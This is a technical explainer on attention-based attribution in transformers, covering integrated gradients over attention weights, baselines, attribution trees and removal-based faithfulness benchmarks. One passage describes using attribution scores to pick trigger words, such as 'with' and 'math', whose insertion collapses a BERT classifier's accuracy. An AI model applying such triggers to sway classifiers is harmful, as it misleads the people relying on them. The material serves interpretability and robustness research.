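Sundararajan and colleagues motivate integrated gradients with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so multiplying the input by its gradient gives a score of zero, even though the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying the input by that gives the correct score, 2 × 0.5 = 1.

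The same thing can happen with an attention weight. Suppose the output depends on one weight a through F(a) = tanh(5a), a curve that climbs steeply from 0 and levels off near 1, and the actual weight is 0.8. The output is then 0.999 and the slope only 0.0067, so attention-times-gradient gives 0.8 × 0.0067, or about 0.005. Integrated gradients gives

0.8 · ∫₀¹ 5(1 − tanh²(4α)) dα = tanh(4) − tanh(0) = 0.999

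which is exactly the change from zeroing the link.

### The ATTATTR formula

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, treat the attention matrices of one layer as if they were the input. Let A = [A₁, …, A_H] stand for the matrices of all H heads in the layer. The scores for the links of head h are

Attr(h) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

Here F(αA) is the model's output on the same text when every attention weight in that layer is multiplied by α. The baseline is zero attention (α = 0), where no position in that layer attends to any position, including itself. The layers below run as usual, and the layers above compute their own attention from the altered states.

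A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over m steps:

Attr(h) ≈ (A_h / m) ⊙ Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h

Hao and colleagues use m = 20, so they scale the layer's attention to 5 percent, 10 percent and so on up to full strength. With m = 1, only the full-strength gradient remains and the formula becomes attention-times-gradient. *Matryoshka attribution* gives the same equivalence for activations.

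Each layer needs its own path, so a 12-layer model needs 240 gradient calculations instead of one. Hao and colleagues report that this takes about a second for 128 tokens in BERT-base on one V100 graphics card.

### The step rule

The sum takes the slope at the far end of each step. In the tanh example the slope is steepest at zero and falls from there, so every step uses a value that is too low, and 20 steps give 0.90 instead of 0.999. Other rules use the same information better:

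| Where the slope is taken in each step | Result with 20 steps |
|---|---|
| At the end (ATTATTR) | 0.90 |
| At the start | 1.10 |
| In the middle | 0.999 |
| Average of start and end | 0.999 |

Papers differ on where in each step they evaluate the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which scores model components with integrated gradients, uses the start. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the middle, because the error then shrinks inversely with the square of the number of steps, while the error of the endpoint rules shrinks inversely with only the number of steps. The midpoint rule needs no extra gradients, so there seems to be little reason to keep the original rule.

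Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, and adding steps if they don't. In the tanh example, ATTATTR's rule needs about 40 steps to come within 5 percent. For ATTATTR, the check takes one extra run per layer, with that layer's attention set to zero.

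Averaging also helps with noise. For the rippled line on which attention-times-gradient gave −0.93 instead of 0.44, ATTATTR's 20-step sum gives 0.34.

### What completeness guarantees

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness. For ATTATTR, this means the scores of all links in all heads of a layer sum to F(A) − F(0), the effect of removing the layer's whole attention output at once. Completeness holds exactly for the integral and approximately for the finite sum used to estimate it.

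In layer 2 of the toy model, ATTATTR gives the same scores as attention-times-gradient because the output is linear in that layer's attention weights, so the gradient is constant along the integration path. The scores add up to 0.33, the effect of zeroing the layer's only head.

The layer 1 scores add up to 0.18, and removing that layer's attention lowers the output by the same amount, from 0.28 to 0.10. Completeness applies to one layer at a time, because scores from different layers overlap here too. The scores from both layers add up to 0.51, but removing the attention in both lowers the output by only 0.28, to 0.

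Nor does a single link's score have to match the effect of removing that link. This becomes clear when the toy model turns its output y into a probability by 1/(1 + e^(−20y)), the saturated case in which attention-times-gradient failed. The results for the layer 2 links from CLS are:

| Link | Attention × gradient | ATTATTR | Effect of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "key" | 0.022 | 0.661 | 0.595 |
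| To "cabinets" | 0.003 | 0.088 | 0.004 |
| To CLS | −0.001 | −0.022 | −0.001 |
| All three | 0.024 | 0.727 | 0.727 |

ATTATTR's scores add up to the correct total, and its score for "key", the most important link, is close to the effect of zeroing that link. But its score for "cabinets" is about 20 times the effect of zeroing that link, and attention-times-gradient is more accurate for both minor links. Zeroing "cabinets" alone leaves y at 0.24, where the probability curve is still almost flat. ATTATTR weakens all three links together, which moves y through the steep part of the curve, and divides the resulting fall in probability among them.

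Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a larger mismatch. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which have actual values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0. The first input is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and gives the second input 0. Yet setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The Shapley value gives each input one half, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

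Integrating gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. This is a sensible convention for dividing credit, but it wasn't designed to predict the effects of single ablations.

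### A path through weakened attention

The intermediate points on ATTATTR's path are states that never occur when the model runs normally. At α = 0.3, for example, every attention row in the layer sums to 0.3 instead of 1. The heads' outputs shrink by the same factor, while the residual connection passes the layer's input through unscaled. After removing an attention weight, Serrano and Smith rescaled the rest to avoid this kind of unfamiliar input.

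The weakness matters most when the output is flat near the actual weights, which is the case integrated gradients is meant to fix, because the score then has to come from elsewhere on the path. In the tanh example, half of the final score comes from the first 14 percent of the path, where the attention weights are smallest and least like those seen in training. How much this distorts scores in real models has to be measured separately from completeness, because the scores can add up exactly to the effect of an unnatural ablation.

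Rescaling each row of αA to sum to 1 wouldn't help. Each row is the actual attention row multiplied by α, so rescaling gives back the actual row for any α above 0. A path made of valid attention rows therefore has to start from a nonzero baseline.

### Is zero attention a neutral baseline?

*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) objects that zero attention isn't a neutral starting point in an ordinary transformer. The residual connection still carries information past the layer, and any heads left active still contribute, so the model may already favor an answer. In the toy model, the starting output is −0.05 for layer 2 and 0.10 for layer 1.

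They conclude that the completeness interpretation fails, and they are right that the scores cannot be read as shares of the output. In the toy model, the layer 2 scores add up to 0.33, more than the whole output of 0.28. The completeness equation still holds, because the scores add up to F(A) − F(0) whatever F(0) is.

Their remedy is to design the model so that its output is the same for every input when attention is zero. Their classifier, which detects when a person wearing sensor-equipped glasses switches tasks, has a single attention head and no connection that bypasses it. This works for a small model designed for the purpose, but removing the residual connections and all but one head from a trained language model would produce a different model from the one being explained. For a trained language model, the practical option is to report F(0) alongside the scores.

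ATTATTR's formula scales all heads in a layer together. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as scaling one head at a time while the others stay active, so part of the objection rests on a misreading. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020), however, describes its own use of integrated gradients as simulating pruning one head.

The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose two heads carry the same evidence, each through one link with a weight of 0.4, and the output is tanh(5(a₁ + a₂)). Scaling the heads together gives each link a score of 0.50. Scaling them one at a time gives each link only 0.035, because the other head alone already produces an output of 0.96. The one-head version's scores sum to the effect of zero-ablating that head, so this version suits a comparison with head ablation. The layer version is better at revealing redundant heads.

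Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argue that integrated gradients can't be applied to attention maps at all, because the maps are computed from the model's features and so can't vary independently of them. This seems too strong, since overriding an intermediate value while holding its inputs fixed is a well-defined intervention, and link zeroing does the same. But it may be that no input text produces the combinations of features and attention along the path, which is a reason to treat the scores with some caution.

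### Other starting points

Uniform attention is an alternative to the zero baseline. If the layer 2 CLS row in the toy model moves in a straight line from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), every row along the path sums to 1. The scores are 0.050 for "key" and 0.007 each for "cabinets" and CLS, about 0.06 in total. "Key" scores far less than the 0.30 it gets from a zero baseline, because its actual weight is only slightly above one third. CLS now has a positive score, because its state is slightly negative and the model attends to it less than uniform attention would. These scores measure only what the layer gains from attending selectively rather than uniformly.

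*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a related path to explain why a head attends to a certain token, rather than how that attention affects the model's answer. Its method, ACC++, scales the query-key scores up from zero before the softmax. The scores are all equal at zero, so the path begins at uniform attention, and the softmax makes every point on it a valid attention row. ACC++ averages the start and end slopes over 64 steps. The same path could also be used to measure how attention affects the answer.

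*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) interpolates the input rather than the attention weights, moving between the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input) of the actual text and those of an altered one. In the running task, the altered text might have "keys" in place of "key". The network computes attention afresh at every step, so all the attention rows sum to 1, though a blend of two words is itself an input the model never receives in use. One path also works for every layer, whereas ATTATTR needs one per layer.

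*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, compares interpolating the input with interpolating internal activations layer by layer. It measures how well the model performs with only the top-scored connections intact. Interpolating the input did better in nine of eleven combinations of model and task, tied in one and did worse in one. The largest gap was 3.20 against 2.07. The scored connections were between components, not single attention weights, but the result favors letting the network compute its own intermediate states.

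An input path needs a baseline too. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. Its own model learns to fill in masked tokens, so the mask embedding is a natural baseline, but most language models have no such token. Using an altered text as the baseline avoids the problem because it makes the comparison explicit. For example, the scores then explain why the model answered differently for "key" than for "keys".

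*LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the vectors entering a layer, and tries both the zero vector and the reading token's own vector as baselines. With the token's own vector as the baseline, its score for reading from itself is always zero, because its vector doesn't change along the path. The method replaces that score with an estimate scaled from the zero-vector baseline's scores, so it still depends partly on the baseline it was meant to replace.

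### Separator tokens and attribution trees

Hao and colleagues tested ATTATTR on BERT-base after training the model on four classification tasks. These included MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2, where it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

In one MNLI example, a head gives large attention weights to links with the separator tokens, which mark where each sentence ends, but those links have very low ATTATTR scores. The highest scores go to links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second, which fits the model's prediction of contradiction. This is only one head on one text, but it agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute short vectors.

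A full set of scores is too large to read, with 144 matrices for each text. Hao and colleagues therefore condense it into an attribution tree, which is meant to show how information from the words comes together on its way to the prediction:

1. Add up the scores of each link over the heads of a layer.
2. In each layer except the last, keep only the links that score more than 0.4 times the layer's highest score.
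3. Take as the top of the tree the token whose links to other tokens have the largest total score over all layers.
4. Go down from the second-highest layer to the first. Whenever a kept link leads from a token in the tree to one outside it, add the link and the new token.
5. Connect every token in the tree to CLS.

The threshold for the last layer is zero because nearly all of CLS's links there have positive scores. Ideally the tree would have as high a total score and as few links as possible, but finding the best tree would mean searching a huge number of combinations. The procedure instead uses a greedy search, which accepts links as it reaches them and never revisits earlier choices.

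In the MNLI example tree, the lower layers mostly connect words within the same sentence, gathering information at "supplement" in the first sentence and "extra" in the second. "Supplement" then receives information from "add something extra", a phrase of similar meaning, and the model predicts entailment. In the SST-2 tree, information from "seldom has a movie so closely" gathers at "has", and information from the later words gathers at "spirit". Both then flow to "matched", and the model predicts positive sentiment.

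On MNLI, the links in the trees were short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three. On SST-2, they grew steadily longer from layer to layer. Hao and colleagues infer that BERT first processes nearby words and then, for pairs of sentences, matches one sentence against the other.

The trees are easy to read partly because they omit information. Like clipping, the threshold removes all evidence against the prediction. Each token also joins the tree only once, which hides any later role it plays. Step 4, as printed, can chain two links from the same layer, although information needs two layers to travel along both. A tree is therefore better read as a rough summary of the strongest supporting links than as a full account of the computation.

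Hao and colleagues also used the scores to choose which heads to prune and to attack the model by taking the words joined by the highest-scoring links in some texts and inserting them into others. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs cut accuracy on entailment cases from 82.9 to 0.8 percent. On SST-2, a trigger containing "nowhere" cut accuracy on positive sentences from 92.8 to 55.0 percent.

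These are large effects from an intervention, so the scores pick out words that can sway the model. They are weaker evidence that the scores rank links correctly, because the only comparison is with the unaltered texts, and inserting other words might also have changed the model's answers. In the entailment cases, some of the changed answers may be right, since a sentence that now mentions math may no longer follow from the first.

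## Do token scores match the effect of removing tokens?

Hao and colleagues found that inserting high-scoring words can change a model's answer, but removing a token and measuring the change tests its score more directly. In published removal tests, the best-performing scores nearly always use gradients. Rollout and attention flow matched removal effects well in one small model, but in larger classifiers rollout usually did worse than raw attention weights. Results from decoder language models suggest that rollout barely predicts the effect of deleting text.

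### How the tests work

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the tokens by score with their order by blank-out effect. If d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In the toy model, the blank-out effects are +0.60 for "key", −0.32 for "cabinets" and 0 for CLS. By size of effect, "key" comes first and CLS last. Rollout and attention flow both put CLS first and "key" last, so their correlation with the effect sizes is −1. With signed effects, "cabinets" comes last and the correlation is −0.5. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a token that strongly opposes the prediction counts as important. Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted update, without CLS's starting score of 1,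 has a correlation of 1 with the effect sizes and 0.5 with the signed effects.

Progressive masking removes many tokens at once, starting with the highest-scored. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use a measure called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC(k) = average over texts of [p(full text) − p(text with its top k percent masked)]

Here p is the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text. They calculate this for k = 10, 20 and so on up to 90, then average the nine results. A higher AOPC means that the top-scored tokens mattered more. Their log-odds score averages the logarithm of p(masked text)/p(full text) instead, so a lower value is better. (Despite the name, it compares probabilities and not odds.)

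AOPC and the log-odds score weight the same drop in probability differently. Drops from 0.99 to 0.50 and from 0.51 to 0.02 both add 0.49 to AOPC, but the logarithms of the new probability divided by the old are −0.68 and −3.24. The log-odds score therefore depends heavily on the texts where masking drives the probability close to zero.

Suppose again that the toy model turns its output y into a probability by 1/(1 + e^(−20y)), which gives 0.996 for the full sentence. In rollout's order, CLS is masked first, which changes nothing, and then "cabinets", which raises the probability slightly. The average fall from 0.996 over the two steps is −0.002. In the order given by Chefer and colleagues' update, "key" is masked first, which lowers the probability to 0.002, and then "cabinets", which raises it to 0.5. The average fall is 0.75.

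For the polarity test, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, remove the token with the largest absolute score from each text and check whether the model's confidence moves in the direction that the score's sign implies. They count a violation if a positively scored token actually suppresses the prediction, so that removing it raises confidence. In the toy model, rollout fails because it gives its top score, which is positive, to "cabinets", and blanking that word raises the output. The gradient-weighted update scores "key" highest and passes.

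This test covers only one token per text, and a violation counts the same whether the effect is 0.001 or 0.5. It is still useful, because presenting evidence against an answer as evidence for it is one of the worst errors an explanation can contain.

### Rank correlation in a small agreement model

Abnar and Zuidema ran the best-known test of rollout and flow on their subject-verb agreement model, which has six layers of eight heads and states of 128 numbers. It predicts the right verb form 96 percent of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they computed the rank correlation between each token's score in the CLS row and its blank-out effect. The averages by layer were:

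| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, where scores are usually read, rollout and flow match the effect of removing tokens far better than raw attention does. This is good evidence that raw weights in upper layers are misleading and that tracing them back to the input helps.

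But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well, at 0.69. The tokens entering that layer have not been mixed yet, so its attention does not need to be traced back. For this model, a user could have read the first layer's CLS row instead of using either method, with little loss.

The first column also depends on where CLS itself ranks. In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only through the residual term, which halves every weight in the CLS row and adds 0.5 to CLS's own entry. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so the fall in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32 must come entirely from CLS moving up the ranking. If CLS has the smallest blank-out effect and moves from last place to first, ρ falls by 6/(n + 1), which is 0.375 for a sequence of 15 tokens. CLS's own share then shrinks with every further layer, so part of rollout's rise to 0.71 may come from CLS moving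 back down the ranking. Leaving CLS out of the correlation would have given all three scores the same value in layer 1.

The match also varied a lot between sentences, with last-layer standard deviations of 0.24 for rollout, 0.22 for flow and 0.39 for raw attention. With that much spread, an average of 0.71 could still include many sentences where the scores match poorly, and someone explaining a single prediction can't tell whether their sentence is one of them.

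Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is more reliable than rollout, but the two are level at the last layer in their blank-out results. Their support for flow comes from a second comparison, with input gradients, where the last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer again did about as well as rollout, at 0.53. Input gradients are themselves an attribution score, and agreement between two scores doesn't show that either is faithful.

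The agreement model is small, has no causal mask and was trained on only one task, whose answer usually depends on a single word. Abnar and Zuidema found much weaker correlations in a larger pretrained model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which was trained to classify sentiment on SST-2. Over 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With standard deviations of about 0.2, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the differences could be due to chance. They reported no blank-out results for this model, so the low correlations may reflect noisy gradients as much as bad attention scores. Still, these results give no reason to expect a correlation of 0.7 outside the agreement task.

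They also looked at two sentences in which BERT had to fill in "his" or "her". Flow gave more weight to the person matching the pronoun BERT rated more likely in both sentences, and rollout did so in one. The examples are good illustrations, but they don't test token removal, and two sentences are too few to show which method is better.

### Progressive masking on five datasets

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 scores on five text-classification datasets, using a different pretrained model for each. Four of the datasets ask for the sentiment of reviews (SST-2, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and one for the topic of news articles (AG News). They used the full test sets of SST-2 and AG News and 5,000 random texts from each of the others. These are the AOPC values for masking from the top, where higher is better:

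| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| AF (flow, attention capacities) | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 |
| Chefer and colleagues, relevance version | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
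| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| AGF (flow, attention × gradient capacities) | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

AttCAT combines attention weights with the tokens' internal states and the gradients of those states. The benchmark used integrated gradients to score the input directly and did not include ATTATTR, so the table has no results for integrating over attention weights.

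Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, all except IMDB. The same is true on those four when the lowest-ranked tokens are masked, which should barely change the predicted label's probability if the scores are good. On SST-2, for example, masking these tokens lowered that probability by an average of 0.221 for rollout and 0.184 for raw attention.

This is nearly the reverse of the result from the agreement model. The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause is hard to identify. One plausible reason is that the pretrained models are deeper, so rollout's rows have more layers over which to become similar. Pretrained models' heavy attention to separators may also contribute.

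AF does better than raw attention on four datasets. Its advantage over rollout can't all come from replacing multiplication with maximum flow, because AF also leaves out the residual term.

AGF has the highest AOPC on four datasets. Its lead is large only on IMDB, where the best score outside the flow family is AttCAT's 0.371. On Amazon and AG News, it beats integrated gradients by 0.005. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that AGF's differences from the other methods are statistically significant, but a difference of 0.005 would hardly matter to a user. On Yelp, AGF comes third, behind AttCAT and a relevance-propagation method that scored 0.443. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews hurt AGF more than the other methods. They didn't test this, and it seems unlikely to fully explain the result, because Amazon reviews also come from ordinary customers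 and AGF comes first there.

AGF's inventors ran the benchmark themselves and did not include a random ranking. Masking up to 90 percent of a text will damage the prediction whatever the order, so part of every AOPC value does not depend on how the tokens were ranked. Without a random ranking, readers cannot tell whether rollout's 0.249 on AG News is better than chance.

Some of the printed numbers also look wrong. In the bottom-masking table, the AF entry for Amazon (0.388, with a log-odds score of −1.923) is identical to the top-masking entry. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the true result is unknown. On SST-2, the ranking by attention gradients alone has an AOPC of 0.354 and a log-odds score of −0.313. With natural logarithms and two classes, an average fall of 0.354 should give a log-odds score of −0.44 or lower, so either one of the figures is wrong or the logarithms have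 a different base. Neither problem affects the comparison between rollout and raw attention, but both are reasons not to read much into small differences between scores.

### Support or suppression?

Liu and colleagues applied the polarity test to VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images. Their tokens can be words or image regions, so the results may not carry over fully to text. The researchers removed tokens in three ways (deleting them, zeroing the attention to them, and replacing them with a mask token or a zero vector) and averaged the results.

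They also measured comprehensiveness, which is the average fall in confidence after removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, and a rank correlation with the size of removal effects. A good score has few violations and high values on the other two measures:

| Score | Violations | Comprehensiveness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 0.136 | 0.360 |
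| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 42.3% | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 | 0.318 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 28.7% | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| Chefer and colleagues, relevance version | 26.5% | 0.194 | 0.299 |
| Chefer and colleagues, generic version | 21.2% | 0.318 | 0.434 |

Raw attention and rollout are barely better than chance at picking a token that supports the answer. Gradient-weighted methods do clearly better, but they still pick a token that opposes the answer in about 20% to 30% of cases.

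The other two columns support the masking benchmark. Rollout scores well below raw attention on both comprehensiveness and rank correlation. On sufficiency, which measures how much confidence the model loses when given only the top-scored tokens, rollout's 0.190 is no better than the random score's 0.189.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor polarity results to attention weights never being negative, which means they can't mark a token as suppressing the prediction. This can't be the full explanation, because Chefer and colleagues' generic update has the fewest violations even though it sets negative products to zero, so its scores are never negative either. A method can pass the test without negative scores as long as it gives its highest score to a token that supports the answer.

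Another of their experiments supports this. In text classifiers built on recurrent and convolutional networks, they multiplied the attention weights by only the sign of the gradient or only its size. On Yelp, violations fell from 31 percent with raw attention to 16 percent with the sign, 15 percent with the size and 2 percent with both. On AG News, they fell from 28 percent to 18 percent with the sign, 7 percent with the size and 3 percent with both. The size helped at least as much as the sign, probably because it moves the top score away from tokens with almost no effect, for which the direction of the change is nearly random.

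Violations were generally rarer in these simpler networks. They averaged 6.9 percent for attention-times-gradient and 9.5 percent for integrated gradients, compared with 28.7 and 41.9 percent in the transformers. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap, but violations rose for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to the text classifiers.

Progressive masking and comprehensiveness can miss polarity errors, even though masking a suppressing token worsens the result on both. Liu and colleagues compared groups of LXMERT examples with different violation rates and found that the other measures hardly differed between the groups. They argue that the next tokens down the ranking usually do support the prediction, so averaging over many tokens hides a mistake at the very top. That mistake matters most to users who look only at the most strongly highlighted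 word.

How well a method's scores match the effect of removing tokens depends on the test. Integrated gradients, for example, are close to the best method on the text classifiers in the masking benchmark, but they have nearly as many violations as rollout on the image questions.

### Decoder language models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined whether explanations of open language models can stand in for explanations of closed ones. They collected rollout scores and removal effects for decoder models. In their main dataset, BoolQ, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false", for 27,516 sentences in 3,270 prompts.

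They computed rollout with the standard formula in Llama 3.1-8B and four versions of Qwen 2.5, all open models. They scored each sentence by summing its tokens' scores in the row for the last position, where the model produces its answer. They compared sets of numbers using r², the square of the ordinary correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

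Rollout scores from two different models agreed closely, with a median r² of 0.861. The effects of deleting sentences agreed much less, with a median r² of 0.399 among the same open models. Noise can't explain the gap, because these models gave identical results when the experiment was repeated. So different models spread their attention over a prompt in much the same way but rely on different sentences for the answer.

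One model's rollout explained almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects, with a median r² of 0.003. The direction of an effect depends on whether a sentence favors "true" or "false", and rollout is calculated without reference to either answer, so comparing it with the size of the effect alone is a better test. The median r² was then 0.040 for rollout, compared with 0.199 for the plain average of the attention weights over all heads and layers and 0.118 for the maximum weight.

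Those comparisons pair one model's attention with a different model's deletions, so they understate how well rollout describes its own model. A rough calculation suggests that this mismatch isn't the main reason for rollout's poor results. A correlation of 0.71, as in the agreement model, would mean that rollout explains about half of the variation in its own model's effects. If two models' effects share about 40 percent of their variation, rollout should then explain about 20 percent of the variation in the other model's effects. Correlations don't have to multiply like this, but 0.040 is far below 0.20. It is also hard to see why switching models would lower rollout's score so much more than that of plain average attention.

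The result doesn't depend much on the details of the prompts. Using only sentences from the passage, without the instructions or the question, lowered rollout's r² with effect size to 0.022, compared with 0.136 for average attention. Deleting single words instead of sentences gave an r² of 0.001 for signed effects, and the r² for signed effects was at or below 0.020 on every other dataset that Chlenski and colleagues tried.

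The bias towards the first token is probably one reason why rollout is so stable but uninformative. Every model in the study received prompts with the same layout, so two models could have nearly the same rollout scores even if neither set reflected what the sentences say. Chlenski and colleagues didn't isolate this cause for rollout, but they found that rollout scores were almost unrelated to average and maximum attention in the same models.

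Attention flow has a similar problem. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it ranked tokens almost entirely by position. Such a ranking can match the effects of removing tokens only when their importance also follows their position.

Rollout did poorly on question answering in *ATMAN*, but Deiseroth and colleagues measured agreement with labels that people had placed on the text, not the effect of removing the labeled words. The labels mark where a reader would find the answer. A model may use other parts of the passage, or may have learned the answer in training, and a faithful score would then differ from the labels. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that rollout highlights irrelevant tokens because its scores don't depend on the target answer. That explanation is reasonable, but their test can show only that the highlighting differs from what people marked.

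### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Removing whole blocks of tokens produces badly damaged text, so some researchers use soft masking, which treats the scores as probabilities. Two common measures work as follows:

- Soft-NS (sufficiency) keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the vectors of the other tokens to zero. The output should stay close to the original.
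- Soft-NC (comprehensiveness) removes each token with a probability equal to its score. The output should change a lot.

Both compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking, and scale the difference by the change caused by setting every input vector to zero.

Huang and Chan point out that these measures favor methods that give higher scores, even when the words are ranked the same. If one method gives three words the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, Soft-NS keeps an average of 1.07 words with the first method and 1.5 with the second. The second method will tend to look better because the model receives more of the text.

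The effect is large in practice. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Raw attention from the last layer kept 17 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.052, while integrated gradients kept 18 and had 0.089. Random scores beat every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and had 0.138, so Soft-NS can't be measuring faithfulness.

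Their corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For π = 0.5, the first set of scores above is raised to the power α = 0.5 and becomes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The second set already averages 0.5, so the two methods now get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

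With the correction, random scores no longer do well on sufficiency, but the real methods don't do much better. Raw attention from the last layer is the only score in the comparison that uses attention alone. Averaged over five datasets, its sufficiency was 0.493 in one of the two main models and 0.461 in the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was 0.768 and 0.507, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores, so it did about as well as random scores at finding words whose removal changes the output.

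Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, but in one of them its lead over DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, depends on a single dataset. In that model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 and DeepLIFT 0.887. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ and DeepLIFT 2.228, while DeepLIFT was slightly ahead on the other four datasets taken together. BoolQ determined the ranking because its scores were on a much larger scale than the others in the average. Scores can exceed 1 because a partly masked text can change the output more than an all-zero input does.

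More worryingly, the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Low values of π test whether a method can find the few words that matter most, which is what most people want from an explanation. Huang and Chan say they can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context to do the task. If the models need more context, the test would be uninformative at low π.

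The correction equalizes the average amount of text kept, but not how the scores are spread out, so two methods that rank words identically can still get different results if one gives nearly all its weight to a few words and the other spreads it more evenly. This difference is reasonable if users will read the scores as probabilities, but less reasonable if they care only about the order.

### Unnatural text

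Huang and Chan acknowledge that soft masking also gives the model input it never saw in training, since some of the sentence's vectors are set to zero. Every test here has this problem, and it gets worse as more tokens are masked. At 90 percent masking, an AOPC test mostly measures how a classifier responds to a string of mask tokens.

That response can distort the results. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a fully masked text a 0.9 probability of being negative. Heavy masking then barely lowers the probability of the predicted label for a clearly negative review, but lowers it by about 0.9 for a clearly positive one, regardless of the order in which tokens are masked. The average therefore depends on the mix of reviews and on the classifier's prediction for fully masked text, so comparing AOPC values between datasets makes little sense. Comparing methods on the same texts is safer because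 that prediction is the same for each method. Even then, a method could raise its AOPC by choosing words whose removal makes a sentence unusual for the model, rather than words that carry evidence.

Liu and colleagues used several kinds of removal, which makes the result less dependent on one artificial input. But deleting a token shifts the positions of the tokens after it, a mask token may have its own meaning to the model, and blocking attention leaves the rest of the text in place around a gap. Averaging the three doesn't remove any effects they share. Checking whether the scoring methods rank the same under each kind of removal would be more informative.

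Huang and Chan distinguish two versions of the test, which differ in how the model sets its attention after tokens are masked. In dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention from the masked text, as it would in normal use. In fixed routing, it reuses the attention weights from the original text, so the output changes mainly because the masked tokens no longer supply their content. The toy model always behaves as in fixed routing.

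Attention-based scores describe the weights of the original run, so fixed routing is the fairer test of whether they describe that run correctly. Dynamic routing better tests what would happen if the word were missing. Huang and Chan's results above, ordinary blank-out and progressive masking all use dynamic routing. A score could therefore accurately describe how information moved through the model on one text and still do badly on all of these tests, because information takes another route once the word is gone.

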